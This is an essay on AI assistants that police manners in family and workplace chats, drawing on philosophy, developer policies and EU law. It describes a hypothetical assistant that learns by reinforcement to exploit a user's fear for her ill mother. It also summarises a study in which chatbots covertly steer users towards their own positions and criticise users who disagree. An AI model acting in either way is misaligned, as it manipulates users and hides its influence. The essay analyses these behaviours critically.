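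Some nudges have no designer. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) describes how they can emerge from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and repeats the ones that score well. Suppose a company scores its assistant by the share of insults that people delete before sending, and the assistant tries different prompts at different times of day. Ana deletes 10% of her insults after a neutral prompt, but 40% after "Mum might see this", shown within an hour of a call from her mother's hospital. The assistant then keeps using that prompt after such calls, although nobody at the company decided to exploit her fear for her mother.

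A person who did this on purpose would clearly be manipulating her. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack reminds his partner Jill that she may lose her job, so that she will be too anxious to resist him in an argument about whose family to visit. The company might never notice that its assistant had learned the same tactic. The audit framework warns that unusual behaviour is harder to detect when every user has a different experience. It highlights the risk to children and teenagers in particular, who may not yet have settled values.

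### Does manipulation need an intention?

Whether the assistant is manipulating Ana depends partly on whether manipulation requires an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible answers:

- Manipulation needs no intention, so software can manipulate people.
- It does need one, so software can't.
- Software manipulates only in a looser sense, or has an influence that resembles manipulation.
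- Manipulation consists in not caring how one's influence works, as the philosopher Michael Klenk argues, so software manipulates to the extent that it operates without such care.
- Software is manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent it from manipulating people, even if they never meant it to.

We don't usually require a fully formed plan before we say that someone has manipulated another person. Marcia Baron thinks people can manipulate others by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her, in an attempt to make them feel guilty that she doesn't consciously intend. Small children also manipulate their parents before they can form complicated intentions.

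The company's position resembles Baron's description, because it wanted fewer insults, trained a system to reduce them and didn't check how the system did so. The last answer on the list therefore seems the most useful, because it identifies people who can explain what happened and fix it. The right answer makes little difference to Ana, who in every case held back because of a fear that had nothing to do with her brother. But the company shouldn't escape responsibility just because no employee chose the prompt. It would deserve less blame if it had tested the assistant carefully and still missed the problem, but it would have to correct the assistant once someone noticed. Blame is a separate question from legality, although the European Union bans some manipulative AI systems.

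The company can't justify using the most effective wording just by pointing out that a prompt has to have some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for the interview. Koralus adds that reliable framing effects are hard to find, and that for many choices a wide range of wordings produces about the same result. The company can therefore often choose wording that doesn't exploit anyone.

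### Advice that leans towards the model's own position

Influence that users don't know about already exists in ordinary chatbots. In November 2026, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, all with Amazon addresses, reported how six language models handled 220 questions with no agreed answer. The subjects were public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. The researchers put each question to each model in four ways, starting a new conversation every time:

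1. They made the model choose between two opposing answers. They treated its choice, which they sampled six times, as the model's own position.
2. They asked it to argue for a given side.
3. They wrote as a user who had been asked the question, was leaning towards one side and wanted help thinking it through.
4. They wrote as a user who faced the decision personally and was leaning towards one side.

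Two other AI models then scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score means that the reply supports the position the tested model had chosen. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans towards that position and s₂ the score when the user leans against it. Then

influence of the model's position, m = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

influence of the user's view, d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

One question was whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Claude Sonnet 5 had chosen "acceptable". One of its replies to a user who agreed scored +1.5, and one to a user who disagreed scored +2.0. For this pair, m is 1.75 and d is −0.25, so both users got advice that favoured asking.

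When told to argue for a side, all six models did so at almost full strength (d averaged 3.87 out of 4) and showed almost none of their own position. When users asked for help with public policy questions, Grok 4.6 pushed its own position most, with an m of 1.52, while the other five scored between 0.04 and 0.31. Three of those five mostly followed the user, and two usually gave no verdict. All six pushed their own positions more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy, which matters for an assistant that gives advice about family quarrels.

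Models criticised users more often when they disagreed with them. In response to the third type of request, 46% of replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly when the user leaned against the model's position, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. A model that was only testing users' reasoning would criticise both groups about equally. The table shows how often the models disclosed having a position of their own.

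| Model | Replies that one-sidedly criticised the user's view | Share of these that disclosed the model's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |
| All six | 31% | 15% |

So 85% of the critical replies gave the user no sign that the model had a view. Suppose Ana is inclined to tell her mother's bank about the loans, and her brother is inclined not to. If both ask a chatbot that favours keeping quiet, Ana may get a list of risks while her brother gets encouragement, and each could mistake the reply for a neutral assessment.

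This is hidden influence in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense, at least if users can't easily find out about it. It is less clearly trickery, because the arguments may be good. On Noggle's account, whether it is trickery depends largely on whether the model left out relevant considerations that supported the user's side.

The study measured what models write and involved no real users. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' advice changed people's judgements even when people knew it came from a bot. They also cite a study in which the effect of ordinary conversation on political views could be too small to detect. They used only one English wording for each type of request, and a forced choice may exaggerate how firm a position is. Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%, so Sonnet usually had less to disclose.

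Models could probably disclose more than they do. In the three models whose internal activity the researchers could examine, a simple classifier could detect from that activity whether the model agreed with the user. On policy questions, it was 88% accurate for Ministral, compared with 53% for a baseline, although Ministral's replies there mostly followed the user. When the researchers pushed this signal the other way, two of the three models reversed their advice. A developer could in principle use such a signal to trigger a notice like "I lean the other way on this".

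### Would being open about it be enough?

Many defenders of nudges accept a publicity test, under which a nudge is acceptable only if the people behind it could openly declare it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A nudge that depends on concealment would stop working, or people would reject it, if its makers declared what it does and why.
2. If they could declare it without either happening, it doesn't depend on concealment.
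3. A nudge that doesn't depend on concealment leaves people able to decide for themselves.
4. So such a nudge is acceptable, provided that its aim is.

The test gives the right answer for the reminder. It also correctly rules out the false statement, since no company could announce "We invent some of these figures". The true statement passes if the company is willing to add "We show you this because it makes people more polite". The robot is a problem for the third step. Its makers could avoid deceiving anyone by announcing that it feels nothing and whimpers to stop people shouting, but the noise might still pressure Ana into giving in.

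Calboli describes a stricter requirement for governments in liberal democracies, which is that people must be able to detect the influence, recognise its aim and resist it. A cooling-off period before a big decision meets this requirement because its purpose is obvious. A default vaccination appointment often doesn't, because people may know about the default without noticing how strongly it affects them.

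Some evidence suggests that telling people about a nudge doesn't weaken it much. In a 2015 experiment by Loewenstein and co-authors, which Calboli cites, the default answers on a medical form still influenced people who had been told about them. Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which warning people that an AI system was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but didn't reliably reduce its influence on them. An honest company can therefore be open about its prompts without making them useless. But a notice may do little to protect Ana, though it would at least let her complain or choose another assistant.

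A notice can also be too vague to help. If a company personalises every nudge, the only statement that applies to all its users may be that its AI "may contain nudges in the public interest". Koralus thinks such warnings would give people as little control as cookie banners do.

Calboli also raises the problem that robots could tailor how open they are about their nudges to each user. A person who wants to lose weight might believe that nudges work only if they stay hidden, and ask a robot never to reveal them. Calboli leaves open whether a robot should allow this, and compares such an irrevocable choice to Mill's example of selling oneself into slavery. The request is more troubling in a family, because the hidden nudges would also affect relatives who never asked for them.

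The second problem is that a robot could collect data on which combination of nudging and disclosure best steers a person. It might learn to explain itself late in the evening, when Ana is too tired to object. The explanation would be true, but the robot would be using it to steer her. Calboli also warns of reactance, the urge to resist when people feel their freedom is threatened. People who discover that a robot is monitoring their reactions may start to avoid it. Calboli has no experiments on either problem. The second problem is easier to prevent, because a company can choose not to reward a robot for finding explanations that people ignore.

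### Asking questions instead of steering

Koralus proposes that AI systems should ask questions instead of nudging people, as a good philosophy tutor does. Such a tutor makes sure students have considered the main questions on a subject and lets them reach conclusions the tutor may not share. Koralus argues that if someone changes their mind because a question made them think, the new view is their own, no matter who asked.

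The aim is what Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which a person's judgement wouldn't change if they considered the relevant questions. Suppose someone who normally orders fish and vegetables from a delivery app is in a hurry. A banner showing today's most popular dish makes them afraid of missing out, so they order that dish instead. They would probably regret the choice if they thought about it, because popularity isn't what they care about in a meal. A good question brings up something the person does care about. For example, an assistant could ask Ana, "What do you want him to do after he reads this?"

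One objection is that choosing the questions also steers people. Noggle lists leading questions among the tools of manipulation and quotes the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's remark that "questions have much to do with the determination of answers". Koralus accepts that questions can be manipulative and that a tutor's own view influences which questions they ask.

An example from Pradhan and colleagues shows how this can happen. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether a small team should make pair programming (two programmers working together on the same code) its regular practice. The model had chosen "no". It asked a user who favoured the practice questions such as "What problem are you actually solving?" and raised doubts about the evidence, but it helped a user who opposed the practice build "a solid case". Both replies favoured the model's position without stating it.

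Koralus answers that the system must aim to help users find the truth using their own judgment, and that users must control it. They would choose which communities' questions it draws on, and those communities would keep revising their questions as they learn. Ana's family could agree on a short list of questions while everyone is calm. The list would still influence them, but they would know what was on it and could change it.

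Pradhan and colleagues' method also suggests a way to check whether questions are fair. A tester could present the same decision twice, with the user leaning towards a different side each time, and compare how hard the assistant questions each choice. This would work well for a decision such as whether to tell the bank about the loans, but less well for an insult, because few people would want an assistant to question Ana's decision to be kind as hard as her decision to be cruel. If a company has decided that its assistant should discourage insults, it would be more honest for the assistant to say "I think this is cruel" than to ask questions that all lead to that answer.

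## Legitimacy: who decides which norms are upheld

An assistant that tells Ana "I think this is cruel" is being open with her and may also be right, but she can still ask who gave it the job of judging her messages. Her question is about legitimacy, the rightfulness of exercising power over people, and it remains open even if the assistant's judgments lead to good results.

Suppose a neighbour guesses the password to a family's account and switches on a rule against insults in the family chat. The rule is sensible, and everyone enjoys the chat more once the insults stop. The neighbour still had no right to impose it, and the family could reasonably switch it off for that reason alone. A group can also legitimately make a foolish rule. If the whole family agrees that nobody may mention football in the chat, an outsider has no right to abolish the rule, even if they find it foolish.

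Legitimacy is broader than standing, which concerns whether a particular critic may blame Ana. Legitimacy also covers acts that blame nobody, such as reading everyone's messages or withholding a message.

Leibo and colleagues hold that a state or corporation acts legitimately if the people subject to its power find the action appropriate. Researchers can measure legitimacy in this sense, and it helps explain how societies survive deep disagreement, since people who lose a vote usually put up with the result if they accept the system that produced it. But people can be mistaken about who has a right to what. If the company falsely told Ana's family that the law required it to read their messages, they might accept the arrangement, but it would still be illegitimate. Acceptance is better evidence of legitimacy when people know what they are accepting and could have refused.

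### A law that makes every chatbot teach politeness

Leibo and colleagues admit that their unease about a law requiring every chatbot to sanction impolite speech comes partly from living in a society with strong norms against government overreach. People in other societies, past and present, might welcome such a law.

A reaction that depends on where people grew up isn't much of an argument. There is also a respectable case on the other side. In 1996 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued, as Leibo and colleagues report, that elected governments may deliberately change norms to make people better off. His examples were campaigns to discourage smoking and encourage condom use. He set a limit, however, which is that such a campaign is justified only if it has no losers. Economists call this a Pareto improvement. If uᵢ is how well off person i is before the change and uᵢ′ is how well off they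 are afterwards, the condition is

uᵢ′ ≥ uᵢ for every person i, and uᵢ′ > uᵢ for at least one.

A politeness law could meet this condition in some families. If a quarrel is a prisoner's dilemma and the assistant's rebukes lead both Ana and her brother to show restraint, both gain. But the law would cover everyone, and it fails the condition if even one person is worse off. Siblings who enjoy trading insults would lose a pleasure. Assistants would rebuke people for ordinary speech when detectors mistake their dialect for anger, and would also rebuke anyone who tells a liar to be ashamed.

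Taken literally, the limit may rule out even Sunstein's own examples. People who keep smoking after a successful anti-smoking campaign face more disapproval than before, and tobacco companies sell fewer cigarettes. A defender could relax the limit by ignoring small losses or losses that nobody has a right to avoid. The politeness law might then pass too, depending on how much a lost joke between siblings matters.

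The limit also does not account for the difference between a campaign and an order to every chatbot. People can ignore a poster, dispute it or put up another one beside it. Under the politeness law, the government's opinion would appear in the tools people use to write to their relatives, and they could not switch to a chatbot without it. On Leibo and colleagues' theory, millions of rebukes a day would also help create the norm the government wanted. After some years it would be hard to tell whether people valued politeness or had got used to chatbots that required it. Elections would then be a weaker check on the law, because the law would have influenced what voters consider proper.

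An elected government can have a right to promote a norm without having a right to use every means of doing so. Leibo and colleagues want a robust way to decide what machines may sanction before they sanction anyone, and suggest looking for ways to make this kind of tinkering by governments harder.

### Four sources of authority

Besides the government, Ana herself, her family or the company behind the chat could decide what the assistant upholds.

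Ana's instruction is the best authority for prompts about her own messages. If she wants the assistant to stop her when she is angry, nobody else has to approve. But her authority doesn't extend to the people she talks to, so she can't authorise the assistant to rebuke her brother. Leibo and colleagues make a similar point about personalised assistants. Someone might set up their own assistant to use racist slurs in private, but once it talks to other people, the group's norms determine what is appropriate. Relying on users' instructions also gives little protection to the people around them, because those who most need restraining are often the least likely to ask for it.

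Rules that the family makes for itself have a better claim to cover everyone in the chat, because the people who must follow them also wrote them and know whether "parasite" is a joke. But Ana's parents, or whoever argued longest, may have decided the rules for the whole family. A community's rule has authority over its dissenters only if they had a fair chance to oppose it and can still try to change it.

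A company that builds an assistant has to answer for what the assistant writes. Leibo and colleagues observe that a social network mostly enforces rules on what its users say, whereas a chatbot's developer also decides what its own product says, much as a firm tells employees how to represent it in public. This responsibility gives the company a strong claim to refuse to write cruel messages. Its claim to decide how siblings may talk to each other is much weaker, and it would be deciding for a huge number of families at once. Developers pay people to rate their models' replies, but this doesn't make the process democratic. A company can tell the raters to apply its written criteria and set their own preferences aside, which is why Leibo and colleagues compare them to a jury.

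Law is the only one of the four that can restrain the other three. In a democracy, the people it binds can vote out those who made it, and courts can strike it down or limit it. But law is too blunt for most social norms. A legislature can define a threat well enough to ban it, but it can't write a rule that distinguishes an affectionate insult from a hurtful one in every household.

These objections suggest dividing the decisions. Ana would decide about prompts on her own drafts, the family about rules for the chat, and the company about what its product will write or take part in. The law would deal with serious harm and set limits on what the others can decide. Some conflicts would remain. If the family voted for prompts on every draft and Ana refused them, both could claim the right to decide. Her claim seems stronger for private prompts meant to spare her regret, and the family's for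 prompts about messages that the rest of them have to read.

### Communities that run their own systems

Leibo and colleagues would rather not have one authority decide for everybody. They propose a large number of AI systems, each adapted to a particular community or app:

1. A developer supplies a general model with basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards.
2. A community copies the model and adapts it, either by writing rules in plain language or by training it further on examples.
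3. The model goes on learning from the community's members, who approve or disapprove of what it says and of each other's conduct.
4. People who dislike a community's norms leave for one that suits them better.

A comedy-writing assistant for a devout country could then differ from one for a secular country, and neither would have to satisfy the other's users. Leibo and colleagues also want communities to disclose any norms they deliberately build in. They recommend testing new norms before they take effect, because a coordinated group can otherwise retrain a system. In 2016, users did this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations.

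The proposal reduces the developer's power without removing it. For example, an extremist network could tell its copy of the model to deny the Holocaust, and the developer would have to decide whether to prevent that. Leibo and colleagues say there is no single answer to when the developer should intervene.

Much of the proposal's appeal depends on the last step. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described how people might choose between towns that offer different public services, so that their moves push each town towards what its residents want. His model assumes that people can move easily. Leibo and colleagues concede that this may not hold in close-knit communities, whose members could find it too hard to switch.

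A little notation shows why this matters. Let v be the value someone gets from their present community, v′ the value they would get from the best alternative, and c the cost of moving. They leave only if

v′ − v > c.

Suppose two communities are equally good for a member until one of them adopts a rule that makes it worse. The member will leave only if the rule's burden is greater than what they would lose by moving to the other community. If they would lose almost nothing, staying is fairly good evidence that the rule is acceptable. But the community can impose quite burdensome rules without losing anyone if members would lose a lot by moving, so in that case their staying shows very little.

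Someone who leaves an online gardening forum may lose only a username and a few acquaintances. Ana would lose much more by leaving her family's chat, because the family uses it to arrange their mother's hospital appointments and she can't replace it with another group. A workplace can be as hard to leave, because an employee who objects to the assistant in the office chat would have to give up a salary to escape it. The employer will usually have chosen the assistant's rules as well, so the community doesn't really run the system.

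Learning from members' reactions also works badly in a family. Leibo and colleagues describe a community's AI system as a public good, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. Each member would therefore prefer that somebody else correct it. The researchers expect too little correction overall, although people may correct it partly to show that they belong. In a family of six, one relative could easily do nearly all the correcting. If that is the uncle who insults everyone, the assistant may learn that insults are normal and present his norms as the family's.

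People who can't easily leave a group need more say in which norms its AI system upholds. A family could give its assistant a short written list of rules that everyone can read, instead of letting it learn from whoever complains most. Each rule could lapse after three months unless the family renews it. However, written rules handle subtle cases poorly. A family could easily write down "no jokes about money" but would struggle to write a rule that captures which insults are affectionate.

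### One person installs it, and it judges everyone

Suppose Ana's mother adds the assistant to the family chat. She agreed to its terms, but it reads what all six relatives write. How much that matters depends on what it does with their words. It seems reasonable to ask for more agreement as the assistant does more to people:

| What the assistant does | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|
| Checks Ana's drafts without reading anyone else's messages | Ana's |
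| Reads the whole chat to understand her drafts | everyone's, because it processes their words too |
| Sends private prompts to each person who writes something harsh | everyone's, to the prompts as well as the reading |
| Rebukes people in front of the others | everyone's, to public criticism in particular |

Giving a company continuous access to a family chat shares much more than showing one message to a friend. Relatives already accept that anyone in the chat can show a message to somebody else, but that is a weak reason to set a lower bar for the second row, as some people would.

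Requiring everyone's agreement gives each person a veto. If each of n people independently agrees with probability q, the chance that they all agree is qⁿ. When q is 0.9, that chance is about 53% for six relatives and about 12% for an office chat with 20 people. A majority vote would be easier to win, but the assistant would then read the messages of people who had refused.

The assistant could instead ignore messages from people who haven't agreed, but its judgements would then be worse, and unfair to the people who have. If Ana agreed and her brother didn't, it would see her angry reply but not the insult that provoked it. An assistant with such a partial view should probably only prompt people privately about their own drafts, and only if they want it to.

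Agreement can also mean little when people fear the consequences of refusing. A relative who says no may seem to be planning to be rude. Ana's teenage cousin depends on parents who want the assistant, and an employee may not dare to refuse a manager. A secret vote would help in a large office, but in a family of six, the others would guess who had objected. The assistant may also encounter people who haven't agreed to it, such as a cousin's partner who joins the chat or a friend whose message someone pastes in, and a household robot can hear every visitor. So the assistant should announce itself when someone joins, and the family needs to ask for agreement again.

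Current rules deal with this only in part. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should act on behalf of its "principals" and give weight to their instructions. Principals include the businesses that build products on Claude (called operators) and the users of those products. Claude should also consider the interests of third parties in a conversation, but it does not act on their behalf. Ana's brother can therefore tell the family assistant to leave his messages alone if he counts as a user, but if he is only someone whose words appear in the chat, his objection is just one of the interests that Claude should weigh.

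Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds everyone who uses its products, forbids tracking people by monitoring their communications without their consent. It makes exceptions for content moderation, for analysis that individuals have agreed to, and for consumer apps "where a user has opted in". A company could argue that a civility assistant is a form of content moderation. The opt-in exception also leaves unclear whether one user can consent for everyone else in the conversation. SpeakSoftly's couples avoided this problem because both partners had agreed to the app.

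### What developers tell their models about moralising

The two developers with the best-known published rules both promise to respect users' autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. It separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Under those principles, commenting on people's manners should be at most a default that users or developers can turn off.

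In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently. Models should instead follow a "chain of command" of applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI defends this by appealing to human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The approach restrains a model that might try to improve Ana on its own initiative, but it restrains the company behind the family chat much less, because that company is a developer and its instructions rank above hers.

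Anthropic gives its models more room for judgement. In the constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues want it to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and to care about their long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". The constitution also lists lecturing or moralising when nobody asked as a familiar failing of overcautious assistants. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, it can voice its concerns but should then do as the user wishes, because people have a right to make decisions within their own lives and purview.

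An insult is a harder case than a bug because it affects someone else. Ana can choose her own words, but Claude should also consider her brother's feelings. The constitution generally relies on judgement rather than strict rules, so it doesn't specify exactly how Claude should respond. Briefly mentioning that the message may hurt him, then helping Ana write a firm but less cruel version, would respect her choice and his feelings better than a lecture or a cheerful list of insults.

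Good principles don't show that the company had a right to choose them. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) describes Claude's constitution as one for a privately governed polity, with Anthropic as the final authority, followed by operators and then users. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect an operator's reasonable product decisions without asking for a justification. An operator could therefore add a civility assistant to its family chat without telling Claude why, though Ana could still reasonably ask for an explanation.

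Publishing the rules makes the power easier to criticise. Anyone can read the constitution, which Anthropic sent to outside reviewers and expects to revise, but users don't vote on it. Their main protection is to choose a different chatbot, which Ana can't do when the chatbot is built into her family's chat.

Developers can also punish. Anthropic reserves the right to warn, restrict or cut off users who break its usage policy. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026. This shows how much power the company has to exclude people, but the figure covers every kind of violation, so it does not measure how often the company uses that power against rudeness.

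### A rule against cruelty to the machine

A recent rule protects the AI system itself. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company intends the ban only for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, and research or testing are exempt.

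Claude mostly enforces the rule by ending conversations, an ability Anthropic gave two of its models in August 2025 as part of its research into the possible welfare of AI systems. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) explains that the company described this as a last resort, for when Claude has refused and tried to redirect the conversation several times. Claude isn't supposed to do it if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or someone else. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that ending the conversation will remain the main response, and notes that the policy's wording doesn't explicitly mention bans. However, the policy's general enforcement powers allow Anthropic to suspend accounts for any violation, so a ban remains possible.

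Ending a conversation requires less authority than a rebuke. A shop worker can stop serving a customer who keeps shouting abuse without claiming any right to improve the customer's character. The rule also concerns how people treat Anthropic's own product, and a company has a better claim to set terms for that than for what siblings say to each other.

It is less clear whom the rule protects. *Should you be nice to your AI?* (2026), a post by the customer-service AI company Unless, points out that the policy gives no reason for the rule. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. The rule prevents harm if Claude has some, and while the question is open it can be defended as a reasonable precaution even if Claude has none. If Claude were known to have none, the rule would look like moralism, since the cruelty would have no victim.

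The same list in Anthropic's policy also forbids using Claude to shame, humiliate, bully or harass people, so Claude has good reason to refuse when Ana asks for a crueller insult. The rule also applies to companies that build on Claude, so a company whose assistant humiliated Ana in front of her family could be breaking the policy.

### Law and standards

The European Union's AI Act bans several practices that a norm-enforcing assistant might involve. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic's policy covers similar ground in different terms:

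| Practice | Anthropic's usage policy | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | forbids subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour by impairing decisions | forbids such techniques if they also cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to |
| Scoring social behaviour | forbids it without notice or consent | forbids scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour |
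| Inferring emotions | forbids it except for medical or safety reasons, but allows analysis that people have agreed to | forbids it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |

The Act's requirement of significant harm excludes many of the manipulative influences that worry philosophers. An assistant that has learned to exploit Ana's fear for her mother may be manipulating her, but if the only result is that she sends fewer insults, a regulator would struggle to show significant harm. Anthropic's rule has no such threshold, so it seems to cover this case. But it binds only users of Anthropic's products, and the company updates the policy every year.

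Whether a civility score is legal depends on how it is used. If the company shared Ana's score with a landlord who then refused her a flat, she would clearly be treated badly in an unrelated context. A score that only she can see would probably be legal, because nobody would treat her worse for it.

The EU ban on inferring emotions at work applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, according to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025. An employer may not use software to detect anger in workers' voices, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban doesn't stop an assistant from judging the tone of a written message. If an employer uses Anthropic's products to recommend discipline, Anthropic's policy also requires that a qualified person with the power to change the recommendation review it first, and that the employer tell the worker AI was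 involved.

The Act does less for families. It puts no duties on people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes, so Ana's mother doesn't break it by switching the assistant on, although the company that supplies the assistant must still comply. The prohibitions also don't specify who in a family has to agree, or who may choose the norms.

Anthropic's policy applies a little more directly to the politeness law, because it forbids using Claude to identify content for a government to censor. But rebuking rude people isn't quite censorship, and a company's policy can't override a law. Anthropic also says it may adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers.

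A technical standard for assistants that influence people could fill some of the gaps. IEEE, an engineering association that publishes such standards, approved a project to write one, P7008, on 15 June 2017. More than nine years later, the project is still active but has produced no approved standard. Its *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* is meant to set out how organisations should design, monitor and evaluate systems that subtly influence behaviour. Organisations would also have to produce documents or other evidence that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm.

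IEEE defines nudges for this purpose as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than the usual definition and would cover both an open prompt to reconsider and a robot's fake whimper. The broad scope makes sense for a standard about process, since a company should have to examine both. But documenting that examination, however thoroughly, doesn't by itself give the company the right to decide how Ana's family talks.

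## Bad norms, dissent and the freedom to break a rule

A family can choose its norms fairly and still choose bad ones. Suppose daughters in Ana's family are expected to look after ageing parents without complaining. Ana and her brother both grew up with this norm, and an assistant that learned from years of family messages would pick it up too. When Ana writes to her brother, "You never lift a finger, you parasite", the assistant could flag the complaint as well as the insult. Both break a norm, but the norm against complaining is unfair to her.

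Other norms are outdated or pointless. People can follow a harmful or useless rule, and expect each other to follow it, as easily as a good one.

### Seven ways to uphold the wrong norm

A machine that upholds norms can go wrong in at least seven ways, even if it detects every breach correctly. Three of these, norm bias, paternalism and the tyranny of the majority, arise when somebody chooses the norms. The designers of a receptionist robot in western Europe might have it ask visitors to uncover their faces, because that is normal in the offices they know. This could offend a woman who wears a veil for religious reasons. Designers are being paternalistic if they make a robot ignore any command containing a swear word for the users' own good, even though the users harm nobody by swearing.

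Letting users vote on the norms creates a different problem, since 51 people out of 100 could impose a rule on the other 49. Majorities have supported racial segregation and opposed votes for women. Requiring a larger majority would stop narrow majorities from imposing rules, but it would also shield old habits from criticism. One such habit is shaking hands, which most people in English-speaking countries do although it spreads germs and some of them dislike being touched.

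People sometimes follow norms they don't support. In pluralistic ignorance, they do so because they wrongly believe that everyone else supports the norm. They may also follow what the sociologist Allan Johnson calls "paths of least resistance", keeping to a norm because that is easier than changing. Everyone in Ana's family might agree that sons should help too, and still phone Ana first whenever their mother has an appointment. An assistant that learned from what they do would send the reminders to Ana. If it sent them to her brother instead, it would be acting on what the family believes, but it might irritate him.

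The remaining two problems are outdated norms and norm change that machines themselves cause. In 2020 many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks, and a robot that kept offering its hand would have seemed reckless. Updating the robot's norms is hard because the first person to abandon a norm looks just like someone breaking it. The first office worker to wear jeans seemed badly dressed until colleagues did the same. A system that updates slowly will rebuke people for starting a change that most of the group will soon welcome, but faster updating may lead it to treat every insult from Ana's uncle as the start of a new custom.

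Machines can also change norms by taking part in social life. If a robot takes over some of a nurse's conversations with patients, people may come to think it normal for a machine to provide care. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests, as a question for research, that people may expect a machine to cooperate with them while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. It is also uncertain whether such habits spread to how people treat each other, since the children who learned to say "bungo" mostly did not use it with a stranger.

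### When nobody wants the norm

Suppose that ten people at Ana's office answer work messages late into the evening. Nine of them hate doing it, but none of the nine complains, for fear of seeming lazy. Each sees the others reply without complaint and concludes that they don't mind, a mistake known as pluralistic ignorance.

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many American students disliked heavy drinking but thought their friends were comfortable with it. Such misjudgments can support much worse norms. In the 1970s Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people wanted strict racial segregation. Bicchieri describes communities in which most parents privately oppose beating children but still do it so that others won't think them weak or uncaring.

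An AI system can reinforce pluralistic ignorance in several ways. If its designers ask the staff which norms it should uphold, people may give the answer they think their colleagues expect. If it learns from what people do, its data will show ten people replying at night. Once it enforces the norm, its reminders become further evidence that everyone supports it. A reminder that "Your colleagues usually reply within an hour" would be true but would make each of the nine feel more alone.

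The same system could help end the misunderstanding. If it asked all ten people privately and then announced that nine of them would rather stop, nobody would have to be the first to object. But they would need to trust it to keep their answers secret, which is hard when their employer chose the software. And if it announced that seven liked the norm, the other three would probably be less willing to speak up than before.

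### How deterring one person can prevent a change

Without such a poll, the norm will change only if somebody stops replying and others follow. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) offers a simple model of this process in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must do something before that person will too. The threshold depends on what the person stands to gain and lose, so two people who hate evening messages equally can have different thresholds if one is more afraid of being sacked.

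Suppose the thresholds in Ana's office run from 0 to 9, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 stops replying on the first evening without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees this and stops on the second evening, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on. If N(t) is the number of people who have stopped by evening t, and F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower, then

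N(t + 1) = F(N(t)).

Here F(n) is n + 1 until everyone has stopped, so one more person stops each evening and the norm is gone after ten.

Now suppose the office has an assistant that reminds people to reply, and its reminder makes one person slightly more cautious, raising their threshold by 1.

| Whom the reminder affects | Thresholds | People who stop replying |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
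| the person with threshold 0 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| the person with threshold 1 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| the person with threshold 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |

In each of the last three rows, the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. But if the assistant deters the first dissenter, nothing changes, and a visitor would conclude that the staff are content. Granovetter warns against such inferences because two groups with almost the same preferences can behave completely differently.

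Granovetter found the same sensitivity when thresholds followed a bell curve rather than being evenly spaced. In a crowd of 100 potential rioters with an average threshold of 25, a tiny increase in how much the thresholds vary can raise the final number of rioters from about six to nearly 100.

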